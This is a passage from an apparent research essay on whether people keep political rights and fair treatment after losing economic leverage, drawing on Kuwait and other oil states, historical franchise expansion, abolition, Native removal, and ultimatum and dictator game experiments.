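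According to *Rentier State Theory 50 years on*, the Gulf states have relied more heavily on exchanging money for loyalty since the 2011 uprisings. The review also cites Steffen Hertog's suggestion that rulers may be changing what they offer citizens while becoming more repressive. Citizens may then get better services but have less freedom to complain when services are bad.

Governments can also learn what people want without letting them decide. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) asked Qataris to choose between competing subsidies and kinds of public spending, and found a clear ranking. A government could use such a survey to cut the benefits people would miss least. This might make its decisions more acceptable, but people still could not stop a cut they opposed.

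### Kuwait's parliament and its suspension

Kuwait long seemed to contradict the idea that oil states do not share power. It began exporting oil in 1946 and elected its first National Assembly in 1963, so the parliament did not come from a need to tax people. Rulers suspended it from 1976 to 1981 and again from 1986. After Iraq invaded in 1990, the exiled ruling family still had money abroad, but it had lost its territory and needed Kuwaitis' loyalty. It promised to restore constitutional government, and elections resumed in 1992.

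According to al Khouri's *Kuwait* (2008), oil supplied 93% of the country's government revenue in the 2007/08 financial year. Yet turnout in the May 2008 election was 70%, and members of parliament questioned ministers about possible corruption. Al Khouri argued that oil wealth could help democratic practices develop by making a country more stable and repression less necessary, but he also noted that the ruling family still had the final say.

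The emir used that final say twice in 2024. He dissolved the assembly in February. Voters elected a new one on 4 April, with a turnout of 62%, according to TRT World's *Kuwait’s Emir Sheikh Meshal accepts government’s resignation*. In May the emir dissolved that one too and suspended parts of the constitution.

Kuwait has not elected a new parliament, and the government has since punished former members. According to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026), the country's highest appeal court sentenced at least five of them to between one and three years in prison on 5 September 2026. The charges included spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers. One case began with posts criticising compulsory fingerprinting and face scans.

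The government has also changed who counts as a full citizen. In August 2026 the emir took the vote from naturalised Kuwaitis, who could previously vote 30 years after becoming citizens, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Kuwait entzieht eingebürgerten Bewohnern Wahlrecht* (2026). The government has also withdrawn citizenship from tens of thousands of people in recent years. Citizenship is therefore an unreliable protection when the ruler decides who holds it. The voting decree would have no effect unless elections returned, so the government may be keeping that possibility open.

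Gulf News' *Kuwait housing loans* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Kuwait issued a decree-law under which the finance ministry pays the interest on citizens' supported housing loans. Kuwaitis have lost their say over such laws but still receive the benefits. Their position resembles relative disempowerment, though critics of the government also face prison.

Dependence on oil helps to explain why Kuwait's emir, who took power at the end of 2023, could close parliament without putting his revenue at risk. It does not explain the timing, because Kuwait also lived on oil when parliament was active. Kuwait's experience shows that people can keep a say for decades without much economic leverage, but can lose it when a new ruler no longer wants to share power.

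### Norway, Alaska and Equatorial Guinea

Outside the Gulf, oil wealth reached governments with very different institutions.

| Place | Government before the oil | What has lasted | Can voters remove those in power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913; first big discovery in 1969 | A savings fund created in 1990 and a limit on how much of it the government spends | Yes |
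| Alaska | Elected governor and legislature from 1959; first giant field in 1968 | A savings fund created in 1976 and yearly payments to residents since 1982, though lawmakers have reduced the payments | Yes |
| Equatorial Guinea | Dictatorship from soon after independence in 1968; oil boom from the mid-1990s | The rule of Teodoro Obiang, who took power in a 1979 coup | No |

In Equatorial Guinea, oil raised income per person to among the highest in Africa for a time, but most people stayed poor. President Teodoro Obiang already controlled the government when the money arrived, and he has officially won more than 90% of the vote in every presidential election since. Voters had never had the power to hold him to a promise, so he did not have to break one.

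Norway's parliament, by contrast, had to answer to voters before it had oil money to spend. The *Kyunghyang Shinmun* column credits Norway's oil fund to cooperation between the government, companies and unions. The limit on spending from the fund is a political agreement that parliament could abandon by an ordinary vote, so it survives partly because parties expect voters to object to overspending. But Norway also taxes its people heavily and needs their work. Its success shows that a strong democracy can manage oil wealth, but not that democracy would survive if people became economically unnecessary.

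Alaska offers a better test because it abolished its personal income tax in 1980 and came to rely mainly on oil revenue. Voters put the savings fund into the state constitution in 1976, and lawmakers cannot spend its principal without another constitutional amendment. The yearly payment has weaker protection because it was created by an ordinary law. When oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the 2016 payment. The state's supreme court upheld his veto in 2017, and lawmakers have since decided the amount each year.

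Voters have not been able to restore the old payments. Walker withdrew from the 2018 election while behind in the polls, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising larger payments, but the legislature would not fund them in full. This does not mean that Alaskans have lost control of their government, since many of them also want schools and roads and oppose a new income tax, and the state could not afford everything. The case shows that a constitutional rule can protect savings better than a popular law protects a yearly payment.

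Alaskans' right to vote does not depend on the state needing their taxes. But that right has support that Kuwaitis lacked, because a governor who tried to cancel elections would face federal courts and the United States government. Those authorities are more likely to intervene while they still answer to voters. Alaska therefore gives some reason to think that elections can survive when a state government no longer needs its people's money, but it does not show whether they would survive if the national government no longer needed that money either.

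## Rights won with and without the power to disrupt

In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, many European governments extended the vote when they feared revolution or needed soldiers. This leverage seems to have won people a say, and several studies have tried to measure how much it mattered. Enslaved people, disabled people and animals also gained legal protection, although they had much less power to disrupt.

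### Revolutions abroad and votes at home

A government's fear of revolution cannot be measured directly, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a proxy. News of a revolution in a neighboring country may encourage radicals and frighten the government. Riots at home would be a poor proxy because reform can cause unrest as well as end it, whereas a voting reform in Denmark is unlikely to have caused a revolution in France.

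Researchers recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938. In each, rival armed groups with substantial popular support controlled important parts of the state for at least a month. In 12 western European countries, one more major event elsewhere in Europe was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. If there were one more such event every year, the rise would eventually reach about 30 points. In a wider group of 21 countries, one more event raised the odds of a voting reform by 75%. This would increase a 4% chance of reform in a given year to about 6.8%.

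Countries that were ready for reform may also have been more exposed to revolutions abroad. Aidt and Jensen calculate that unmeasured differences between countries would have to matter 2.5 to 5.9 times as much as the ones they measured, such as income, education and war, to explain the whole result. The spread of ideas is harder to rule out. Their method removes the effect of changes in opinion that reached all of Europe at once, but ideas about equality may pass between neighbours as fear does.

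Some reformers did say they were afraid. Lord Grey, whose government passed Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution led to democratic reforms in Africa too.

An elite that fears revolt can choose repression instead of reform. In Aidt and Jensen's version of the Acemoglu and Robinson model, the elite extends the vote only if repression would cost it more than democracy, counting all future years. In the earlier example, democracy cost the rich 6,400 in total, so they would choose repression if it cost less. If repression became cheap enough, reform would stop even if people were as ready to revolt as before.

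### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, tested three explanations for how members of the House of Commons voted on the reform bill on 22 March 1831: public opinion, political advantage and fear of revolution. They found that peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part. Violent unrest in towns influenced members somewhat, but unrest in the countryside did not.

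Rural unrest did influence voters. In the Swing riots, which began in 1830, English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines that were taking away their winter work. The same two economists counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of 244 English constituencies and compared the counts with the 1831 election results. They found that voters who had seen the violence up close were more likely to support reformers.

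The labourers themselves gained little. The authorities hanged 19 and transported about 500 to Australia. The Reform Act gave the vote mainly to middle-class men, and most farm labourers did not get it until 1884. A government that fears revolt needs to win over only enough of its opponents to make the revolt fail. Aidt and Jensen note that many potential leaders of a revolution in this period were middle-class, so a small extension of the vote could be enough to prevent one.

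### Military service and the vote

Aidt and Jensen also find some evidence that war led to voting reforms, which fits the theory that rulers gave rights to the men they needed as soldiers. In 1918 Britain extended the vote to almost all men over 21, and to men aged 19 or 20 who had served in the war. The same law barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting men too young to vote and sending many of them to Vietnam.

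Conscription has not always brought an equal vote. Prussia conscripted men for a century after 1814, but from 1849 to 1918 its voting system gave the votes of the richest taxpayers far more weight than everyone else's. Some people have also gained the vote without military service, as women did in New Zealand in 1893.

Rights won through military service can also disappear when the need for soldiers has passed. About 180,000 Black soldiers fought for the Union in the American Civil War, and a constitutional amendment of 1870 banned racial restrictions on voting. After the federal government stopped enforcing the amendment, southern states used taxes, literacy tests and violence to stop most Black men from voting. They took the vote away while their cotton farms still depended on Black workers, contrary to Acemoglu and Robinson's assumption that nobody can take the vote back.

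### Industrial workers

In *Democracy and the class struggle* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2019), the sociologist Adaner Usmani argues that poor people won democracy because they could disrupt the work that made elites rich. He disagrees with Acemoglu and Robinson, arguing that the threat of sudden rebellion mattered less. Workers can act together more easily in large workplaces, and those in key industries have more leverage.

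Usmani measured this capacity by the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport, using data from dozens of countries. Countries became more democratic as the share grew. Powerful landlords had the opposite effect, partly because many of them relied on forced labour and could not move their land abroad.

His measure counts jobs rather than strikes, and industrial growth brought many other changes. The Soviet Union had a huge industrial workforce but banned independent unions and remained a dictatorship for decades. In the United States, manufacturing's share of jobs fell from about three in ten in 1950 to fewer than one in ten today, and Americans kept the vote. This is some reason to think voting rights can outlast the leverage that won them, although employers still needed workers in other industries.

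In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group dominated each major movement against a government between 1900 and 2006. Movements dominated by industrial workers were the most likely to lead to democracy. The evidence for middle-class movements was weaker, and movements led by peasants rarely succeeded. Peasants may have lacked the power to change the government, or, as Dahlum and colleagues point out, they may have been less interested in democracy.

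El Salvador is a useful comparison because the same dictator, Maximiliano Hernández Martínez, faced both kinds of movement. Dahlum's *Joining forces* contrasts a peasant campaign of 1932 with the broad coalition that succeeded in 1944. In 1932 the army killed at least 10,000 people, most of them Indigenous peasants. In 1944 bank staff, doctors, shopkeepers, railway workers and civil servants went on strike, and Martínez resigned within days. He could not run the country without them. Their victory was brief, because another officer seized power that October.

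### When soldiers refuse to shoot

Protesters can also win if a ruler's own forces stop obeying. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made this a central part of their argument in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), which compares peaceful and violent campaigns to overthrow governments or gain independence. Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) extends the record to 628 campaigns between 1900 and 2019. Among the 565 that had ended, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded outright, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

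Chenoweth argues that peaceful campaigns do better because they attract more people from more parts of society, including some with ties to those who keep the ruler in power. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. In South Africa, many white business owners came to support the movement against apartheid after strikes, boycotts and sanctions. The ruler's weakness can matter too. Persuasion's *Protests Are Not Emotional Support Groups* (2026) points out that Georgia's president, Eduard Shevardnadze, could not pay his police before protesters forced him out in 2003.

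A few refusals may not be enough. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The Chinese government found other commanders who would, and the army killed at least several hundred people.

Researchers disagree about how much better peaceful resistance works than violent resistance. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalysed the data from Chenoweth and Stephan's book. They found that the book had misreported some results and that others changed after modest adjustments to the statistical methods. They conclude that the data do not clearly support a large advantage for peaceful campaigns. Their criticism weakens the leverage premise less, because that premise does not depend on whether people resist peacefully.

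Peaceful campaigns have become less successful. Their success rate reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. In *Can nonviolent resistance survive COVID-19?* (2022), Chenoweth reported the lowest rates in more than a century. Moneycontrol's *Even as Iranians Rise Up, Protests Worldwide Are Failing at Record Rates* put the rate for the early 2020s at perhaps one in six, though that covers only a few years.

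Governments have learned to infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence, but in 2020 Chenoweth thought changes in the movements themselves explained more of the decline. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010. Movements had also come to rely too much on demonstrations. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), strikes and boycotts often weaken a government more than huge crowds do. These explanations are hard to separate, because better surveillance and harsher punishment may be among the reasons fewer people take part.

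The decades when mass protest promoted democracy may have been an exception. *Only a moment in time?* (Dahl et al., 2026) finds that it did so only from the early 1980s to the 2010s. Earlier protests helped remove rulers but did not make democracy more likely. In Ethiopia, for example, protests and strikes helped bring down the emperor in 1974, but a military dictatorship replaced him.

Protesters have still won since then. Swissinfo's *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?* describes recent movements in Bangladesh and Nepal as successes. In Bangladesh in 2024, the prime minister fled after the army decided not to fire on protesters. A ruler with armed machines instead of soldiers might still have to fear strikes, but only while he needed people's work.

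### The abolition of slavery in the British Empire

Enslaved people in the Caribbean did very valuable work, but they could not vote in Britain or legally refuse to work. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807 and in 1833 passed a law ending slavery in most of the empire. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost it about 1.8% of national income a year for 60 years.

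Enslaved people had some leverage because they could revolt. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain turned against slavery as its Caribbean colonies became less valuable, and that revolts there hastened abolition. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave economy was still growing when Parliament banned the trade. Revolts could have hastened abolition whichever of them was right about the economy. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue had already defeated several European armies and founded Haiti in 1804, so British politicians knew that a revolt could succeed.

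In December 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work and demanded wages, and the strike became a revolt. Troops and militia defeated it within weeks, and the authorities executed more than 300 people. The following year, a House of Commons committee heard evidence on whether granting freedom would be more dangerous than withholding it. Even a failed revolt was expensive to suppress, and a later one might succeed.

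But revolts did not always bring freedom. Troops crushed one in the British colony of Demerara in 1823, and slavery continued there for another decade. The Jamaican revolt came when enslaved people had stronger allies in Britain. White mobs in Jamaica destroyed the chapels of missionaries they blamed for the revolt, and some of these missionaries then campaigned in Britain. More than a million people signed petitions against slavery in 1833. The Reform Act had also left fewer members of Parliament who defended the planters.

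Kaufmann and Pape argue that religious reformers succeeded partly because governments needed their support in a closely divided Parliament. Most of the reformers had little to gain for themselves, so conviction better explains why they campaigned, while their votes help explain why ministers listened. Even so, Parliament was more generous to the people with the most influence. When it abolished slavery, it gave slave owners £20 million in compensation. It gave enslaved people nothing and made most of them keep working for their former owners without pay for several years.

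### Disabled people

Disabled people have won some rights by causing disruption. A 1973 law banned discrimination against them in programmes funded by the United States government, but officials delayed the rules needed to enforce it. In April 1977, about 150 people occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, and the government signed the rules. The protesters had help from allies, including the Black Panther Party, which brought them food.

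Children with intellectual disabilities are a better test, because they could neither vote nor organise a protest. In the early 1970s, American public schools excluded about a million disabled children. Parents in Pennsylvania sued and won access to education for children with intellectual disabilities, and in 1975 Congress required public schools to teach disabled children. But the children's parents could vote and go to court, and many other voters had a reason to support them, since anyone can become disabled or have a disabled child.

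In Nazi Germany, disabled people lost the protection of law. Official propaganda described them as a financial burden, and from January 1940 to August 1941 the government killed about 70,000 of them in gas chambers. Many of the victims could do little or no work. Bishop Clemens von Galen denounced the killings in a sermon in August 1941, and Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing three weeks later. Historians disagree about how far the sermon caused the order, but the Nazis did not want to lose Catholic support during the war. After the order, doctors and nurses went on killing patients with drugs and starvation until 1945.

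### Animals

Animals cannot petition, negotiate or promise to comply, so the compliance argument gives no reason to consult them, but people have still passed laws to protect them. In 1822 the British Parliament made it a crime to treat cattle, horses and sheep cruelly. In 2018, almost 63% of voters in California supported a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, even though it was likely to raise food prices.

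Protection is often weakest where it would cost people most. The United States has had a law on humane slaughter since 1958, but the government does not apply it to chickens, and Americans slaughter more than 9 billion of them a year. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a ruler with a little goodwill provides only what takes little sacrifice. The British campaign against the slave trade fits less well, because voters and politicians accepted large losses for people they would never meet.

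The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and cars replaced them. Cruelty laws still protected the remaining horses, but gave nobody a reason to keep as many. Unlike horses, people have rights of their own and can defend them, but a law against cruelty does not guarantee them a living either.

In all these cases, the people who secured protection for others had some leverage, usually as voters. The protected groups therefore did not need leverage of their own, but it mattered that someone who cared about them had it. If most people lost their leverage at once, they would have no such allies outside the ruling group and would depend on the values of those in power.

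### Native nations after 1815

For much of the eighteenth century, Native nations in eastern North America could choose between European empires that competed for their trade and military support. In *The Middle Ground* (1991), the historian Richard White argues that Europeans and Native people around the Great Lakes had to accommodate one another because neither side could get what it wanted by force.

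After France surrendered Canada in 1760, the British no longer had to compete with the French for Native support. General Jeffery Amherst cut the gifts of gunpowder and other goods that Native leaders expected from an ally. In 1763 warriors from several nations captured eight British forts, and the British went back to giving gifts because Native nations could still make war too expensive for them.

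Competition soon returned, and in the early 1790s the Creek leader Alexander McGillivray received payments from both Spain and the United States. During the War of 1812, Britain fought alongside Native nations and at first demanded a territory for them in the peace talks. It then dropped the demand and accepted an American promise to restore the rights and land that Native nations had held in 1811. The United States did not keep the promise, and Britain did not enforce it. In 1819 Spain agreed to give up Florida, which left Native nations in the region without a rival empire to turn to.

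The Creeks had already learned that helping the United States would not protect them. In 1814 General Andrew Jackson made them give up more than 20 million acres, including land that belonged to Creeks who had fought on his side. The Cherokees tried to protect themselves by adopting a written constitution in 1827, founding a newspaper and going to court. American missionaries and thousands of petitioners, many of them women, opposed their removal.

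In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which allowed the president to offer Native nations land west of the Mississippi in exchange for their land in the east. The House approved it by 102 votes to 97, so the bill would have failed if three supporters had voted no. Under the law the exchange was voluntary, but in 1838 the army forced most of the Cherokees to leave, and thousands died.

Native nations would probably have lost some leverage even if Britain and Spain had stayed. The population of the United States grew from about 7 million in 1810 to 13 million in 1830, settlers wanted land for cotton, and prospectors found gold on Cherokee land in Georgia. The experience of Native nations is still closer than most to the situation that Kulveit and colleagues fear, because the United States wanted their land and had little need for their labour or taxes.

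The United States still needed soldiers to remove the Cherokees, settlers to farm the land and voters to support the government. Every other ruler in these cases also depended on many people, though not always on the people whose rights were in question. No past ruler could do without people altogether, so no historical case directly tests what would happen to a whole population that had lost its leverage.

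## Laboratory experiments in which one side cannot refuse

An experimenter can take away people's leverage for a few minutes and see how others treat them. One player divides some money, and the experimenter decides how much the other players can do about the division. If groups of players differ only in this leverage, it probably explains any large difference in how the money is divided. These experiments also show what people put up with when they can do little about a decision, which helps in judging how much their acceptance reveals.

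### Ultimatum and dictator games

In the ultimatum game, which the economist Werner Güth and two colleagues introduced in 1982, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but many people refuse small offers, so even a selfish proposer has reason to be generous. If everyone accepts $5 out of $10 but only three people in ten accept $2, a proposer who offers $5 keeps $5, while one who offers $2 keeps $8 three times in ten, or $2.40 on average.

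The dictator game is the ultimatum game without the recipient's power to refuse. The first player's decision is final, so fear of refusal cannot explain a gift. Huijsmans, Vahed and colleagues (2024), in *Competing fairness ideals underlie wealth inequality across decision contexts*, had 108 people play both games online with $1 to divide. They offered an average of $0.44 in the ultimatum game and gave $0.28 in the dictator game, about a third less.

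Christoph Engel's *Dictator Games* (2011) combines the results of more than a hundred experiments and puts the average gift at about 28% of the money. But about 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. The amount a person without leverage receives therefore depends heavily on who is deciding.

The dictator game is a demanding test of goodwill because players lose a dollar for every dollar they give away. Players who gave nothing might still have provided medicine that cost little and helped a lot, as the slightly caring ruler does in the formal models. The test is easy in another way, because dictators give away only money and keep control of the decision.

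Huijsmans and colleagues also gave each player a bonus of $0.19, $0.75 or $3.00 before the game. Dictators with the largest bonus gave an average of $0.45 to recipients with the smallest, more than the $0.31 they gave to recipients with the same bonus. Even so, the richer player ended with $3.55 and the poorer one with $0.64. When the poorer player could refuse, the average offer rose to $0.67.

Real wealth can make people more generous still. Huijsmans and colleagues describe an earlier study in which about 45% of millionaires in a dictator game gave the whole sum to a recipient of average means. Because the money was trivial to them, the result supports the idea that abundance would make rulers generous with welfare, though not necessarily with power.

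### Who takes advantage of weakness

In a range of cases between the two games, people can refuse but do little damage by refusing. Van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, studied one such case with first-year students at Leiden University. Each student divided 100 chips with a recipient. For some students, a refusal would leave both players with nothing, while for the others it would reduce both players' shares by only 10%.

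Beforehand, the students had made nine choices about how to divide points between themselves and another person. The researchers used these choices to classify 89 students as prosocial, meaning they preferred equal or jointly beneficial outcomes, and 71 as self-interested.

| Students dividing the chips | Mean offer when refusal leaves both with nothing | Mean offer when refusal costs both 10% |
|---|---|---|
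| Prosocial | 48.4 | 44.8 |
| Self-interested | 45.8 | 31.7 |
| All | 47.3 | 38.7 |

Only the self-interested students offered significantly less to a weak recipient. They expected that recipient to be less satisfied and more likely to refuse, so they did not lower their offers by mistake. When recipients were strong, the two kinds of student made almost the same offers. Treating people well while they have leverage is therefore poor evidence that a power-holder would treat them well without it.

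The self-interested students gave more than fear of refusal can explain. A student who offered one chip, and was certain to be refused, would still keep 90% of the other 99, or about 89. The average self-interested student offered 31.7 chips and kept only about 68. Most people who put their own interests first apparently still care somewhat about fairness, or at least about looking fair to the experimenter.

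Recipients also cannot reject an offer as unfair if they don't know that it is. In another experiment, van Dijk and colleagues made each chip worth twice as much to the student dividing them as to the recipient. Self-interested students offered 57.9 chips when the recipient knew this and 43.5 when the recipient did not. Prosocial students offered 59.1 and 55.6, a difference that could be due to chance. Even informed recipients got fewer than the roughly 67 chips needed for an equal share of the money.

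*Fairness Considerations When I Know More than You Do* (Overgaauw, Güroğlu and Crone, 2012) found a similar effect by hiding coins from recipients. Twenty-two young adults offered an average of 4.88 coins out of 10 when the recipient could see them all. When the recipient could see only six, they offered 3.64, more than half of the visible coins but well short of half the total. The mayors in Brazil had the same opportunity when their budgets grew and voters did not know by how much.

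### Weak recipients and powerless ones

In *Less power or powerless* (2008), Handgraaf and colleagues found that people dividing money offered recipients less as the recipients became weaker, but offered more again when recipients were completely powerless. The researchers traced this rise to a feeling of social responsibility that only completely powerless recipients evoked. If fear of refusal were the only influence on offers, these recipients should have received the least.

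One explanation is that giving the recipient even a little power makes the game look like bargaining. A person facing a weak recipient may ask how little she will accept. If the recipient cannot respond at all, there is no bargaining, and her share plainly depends on the person deciding. An earlier experiment by van Dijk and Vermunt fits this explanation. According to *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, dictators felt more strongly than proposers in the ultimatum game that they ought to share the money fairly.

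Recipients did not foresee the higher offers. They preferred to have more power and expected to do especially badly with none. Their preference was still sensible if they could not be sure who would be deciding, because a sense of responsibility may raise the average offer while leaving a powerless person unprotected from someone who does not feel it.

*Less power or powerless* is the best experimental evidence that people who lose all leverage might fare better than people who lose most of it. A later experiment gives this idea less support. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students at a Finnish university into groups of four. In each group, one proposer divided 100 points in every round, and three responders received equal shares of whatever the proposer gave up. Each responder had to receive at least 10 points, so the proposer could keep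 at most 70. An equal division would have given everyone 25.

From the third round, in three of the four versions of the game, responders could each put up to 10 points into a common pot to refuse the division. The more they put in together, the greater the chance that the proposer would lose that round's points, up to 95%. Responders lost whatever they put in, whether or not the refusal succeeded, but kept the rest of their shares. Each therefore had a reason to leave the refusing to others, as people may have when a protest would benefit them all.

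In the easy version, one responder acting alone could have a good chance of refusing successfully. In the medium version, the chance rose steadily with the total paid. In the hard version, refusal was likely to succeed only if all three responders paid the maximum, and in the impossible version they could not refuse at all. The game lasted 20 rounds, though the students did not know this.

| Joint refusal | Mean offer to the three responders | Proposer's average earnings per round | Each responder's average earnings per round | Successful refusals per group |
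|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.8 | 22.5 | 19.9 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 62.6 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 4.3 |
| Hard | 52.4 | 48.0 | 14.8 | 0.3 |
| Impossible | 51.2 | 50.1 | 16.6 | None |

Average offers were higher where refusal was easier, but when Gordon and Puurtinen compared them in pairs, only the difference between the easy and impossible versions was significant. Part of that difference may be chance, because in the second round, before anyone knew about refusal, proposers already offered 56 points in the easy version and 46 in the impossible one. Still, as soon as proposers learned about refusal, offers rose to 67 in the easy version, compared with 49 in the impossible one. Offers in the easy version rose before anyone had refused, so proposers were responding to the threat of refusal rather than learning from losses.

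Powerless responders received about the same offers as weak ones, with no sign of a large rise when responders lost all power. But each of these two versions had only 16 groups, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference of several points in either direction. The number of recipients may also matter, because a person who decides for one powerless stranger may feel more responsible than a person who decides for three. Proposers may also have thought it fair to keep half and leave half for the three responders, even though each responder then got only a third as much as the proposer.

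Weak responders ended with fewer points per round than powerless ones, 14.8 compared with 16.6. They received slightly larger shares but spent some of their points on refusals that almost always failed. Gordon and Puurtinen did not test this difference, but it is consistent with the formal models, in which people with a little leverage can lose more by resisting than they gain.

Leverage also reduced the group's total earnings. Together, the four players kept about 82 of every 100 points in the easy version and all 100 in the impossible one. The missing points went into the pot or disappeared when a refusal succeeded. Responders in the easy version were still better off because the proposer earned less than half as much.

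Another experiment separates goodwill from bargaining. Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, varied the balance of power and found that it changed offers but not how much people donated. On this evidence, a power-holder who stops needing people does not become less kind, but no longer adds to that kindness out of fear of refusal. *Less power or powerless* gives a different account, in which facing someone with no power changes how responsible people feel. Some generosity remains in both accounts, but neither gives a reason to expect as much of it as people could win by bargaining.

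### What responders learn to tolerate

In Gordon and Puurtinen's experiment, responders tried to refuse about as often in the hard version as in the easy one, in roughly a quarter of their decisions, even though proposers in the hard version made many more greedy offers. Attempts to refuse became rarer over time in every version.

When the proposer offered between 30 and 40 points in total, responders tried to refuse 54% of the time in the easy version and 40% in the hard one. In the hard version, the average offer they tried to refuse also fell as the game went on, so responders came to tolerate divisions they would earlier have opposed. Gordon and Puurtinen treat this result cautiously because people could respond only to the offers they received, which were lower in the hard version.

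Playing the impossible version did not seem to change what responders considered fair. After the game, they said a fair proposer would keep 32 points, close to the 30 that responders named in the easy version. Proposers in the impossible version had kept about 49. If this pattern is right, powerless responders put up with divisions they still considered unfair. Proposers' views of a fair share differed more between versions, from 30 points in the easy one to 45 in the impossible one, but the differences were not significant, and the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

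*Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders* (Chowdhury, Rangaswamy and Kolte, 2026), a review of 31 studies, finds that people are least likely to refuse unfair offers in the impunity game, in which a responder who refuses loses her own share but the proposer keeps his. Some people still refuse and give up the money, apparently to avoid accepting an inferior position.

### When a restriction becomes certain

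People's opinions can change as well as their behaviour. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons tested this in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), using a proposal to lower city speed limits. All participants read that lower limits would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that the change would probably happen but that officials might still vote it down.

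People who thought the change was certain supported it more than people who had heard nothing about a decision. Those who thought there was a small chance it would fail supported it less than people who had heard nothing. People who may be able to escape a restriction can come to value the freedom they are about to lose, while people who cannot escape it have a reason to look for its advantages.

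In *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018), Laurin found a similar change outside the laboratory. San Francisco residents became less opposed to a ban on selling plastic water bottles soon after it took effect. After Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, people viewed him more favourably than they had just before it, including some who disliked him. Nothing important about the ban or the president had changed in those few days except that both had become part of everyday life.

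These changes in opinion were modest, and a speed limit is a small burden compared with losing one's say in government. Still, the result suggests how people in power could gain acceptance for a decision without improving it. Announcing the decision as final may work better than inviting objections, provided people believe the announcement. People who doubt that a decision will last may keep opposing it, even if they have no means of stopping it.

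Powerlessness may also affect whether people notice unfairness. The sociologist Lisa Wade describes a study by Takuya Sawaoka and colleagues in which more powerful people were quicker to recognise that someone had mistreated them and more likely to act on it. In PsyPost's *Powerful people are quick to notice injustice when they are the victim*, one of the researchers suggests that slower reactions could make powerless people easier to exploit. A government that relied on complaints to find its mistakes would then receive the fewest from the people it had the most opportunity to mistreat.

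Other people conceal what they think. Koning, Steinel and colleagues (2011), in *Power and deception in ultimatum bargaining*, found that recipients deceived more often to get a better offer when they were weak, partly because they worried about receiving a low one. In politics, a person who depends on an official's goodwill has a similar reason to profess support she does not feel. Surveys may then record high acceptance in a population that would abandon its rulers as soon as it was safe, as East Germans did in 1989.

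### Being heard without having influence

Lind, Kanfer and Earley studied the effect of letting people speak after a power-holder's decision is final in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990). The experimenter set a goal for students about to work on a task. Some students could give their opinions before the experimenter set the goal. Others could speak only afterwards, when nothing they said could change it, and the rest could not give their opinions at all.

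Students who spoke before the decision thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke too late to influence the decision still thought the procedure fairer than did those who could not speak at all. Feeling in control of the outcome explained only part of the benefit of being heard. People may also value a hearing because it shows that someone considers them worth listening to.

A power-holder gives up almost nothing by holding a hearing too late to change the decision, so such hearings would be an even easier replacement for votes than a consultation that could still change it. They may also suit the people who have lost most. Rotterdam School of Management describes research by Marius van Dijke and colleagues in which people low in a hierarchy responded more strongly to fair procedures.

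But *Ranking Low, Feeling High* also found a stronger response among people who felt powerful, perhaps because of their experience or the respect of others. A person can have a low rank without feeling helpless. If losing leverage also took away their sense of power, people might stop caring about procedures that could no longer bring them anything.

Empty hearings can also fail because of a "frustration effect", described by the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues in 1979, in which a chance to speak makes people more dissatisfied when the result remains bad and others agree that it is unfair. The students in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* had one short hearing on a goal of little lasting importance, but citizens who attend such hearings for years can compare what they said with what the government did. An empty consultation is therefore likely to work best when it is new,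 the issue is minor, or people cannot easily find out whether anyone else objected.

### What acceptance can reveal

These results make acceptance weaker evidence of good treatment when people have no leverage. Suppose half of a government's decisions treat people well, and people who can resist accept 90% of those decisions and 30% of the bad ones. A decision they accept then has a 75% chance of treating them well, or 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3). Suppose they then lose their leverage and accept 95% of the good decisions and 85% of the bad ones. An accepted decision now has only a 53% chance of treating them well, barely more than the 50% chance for all decisions.

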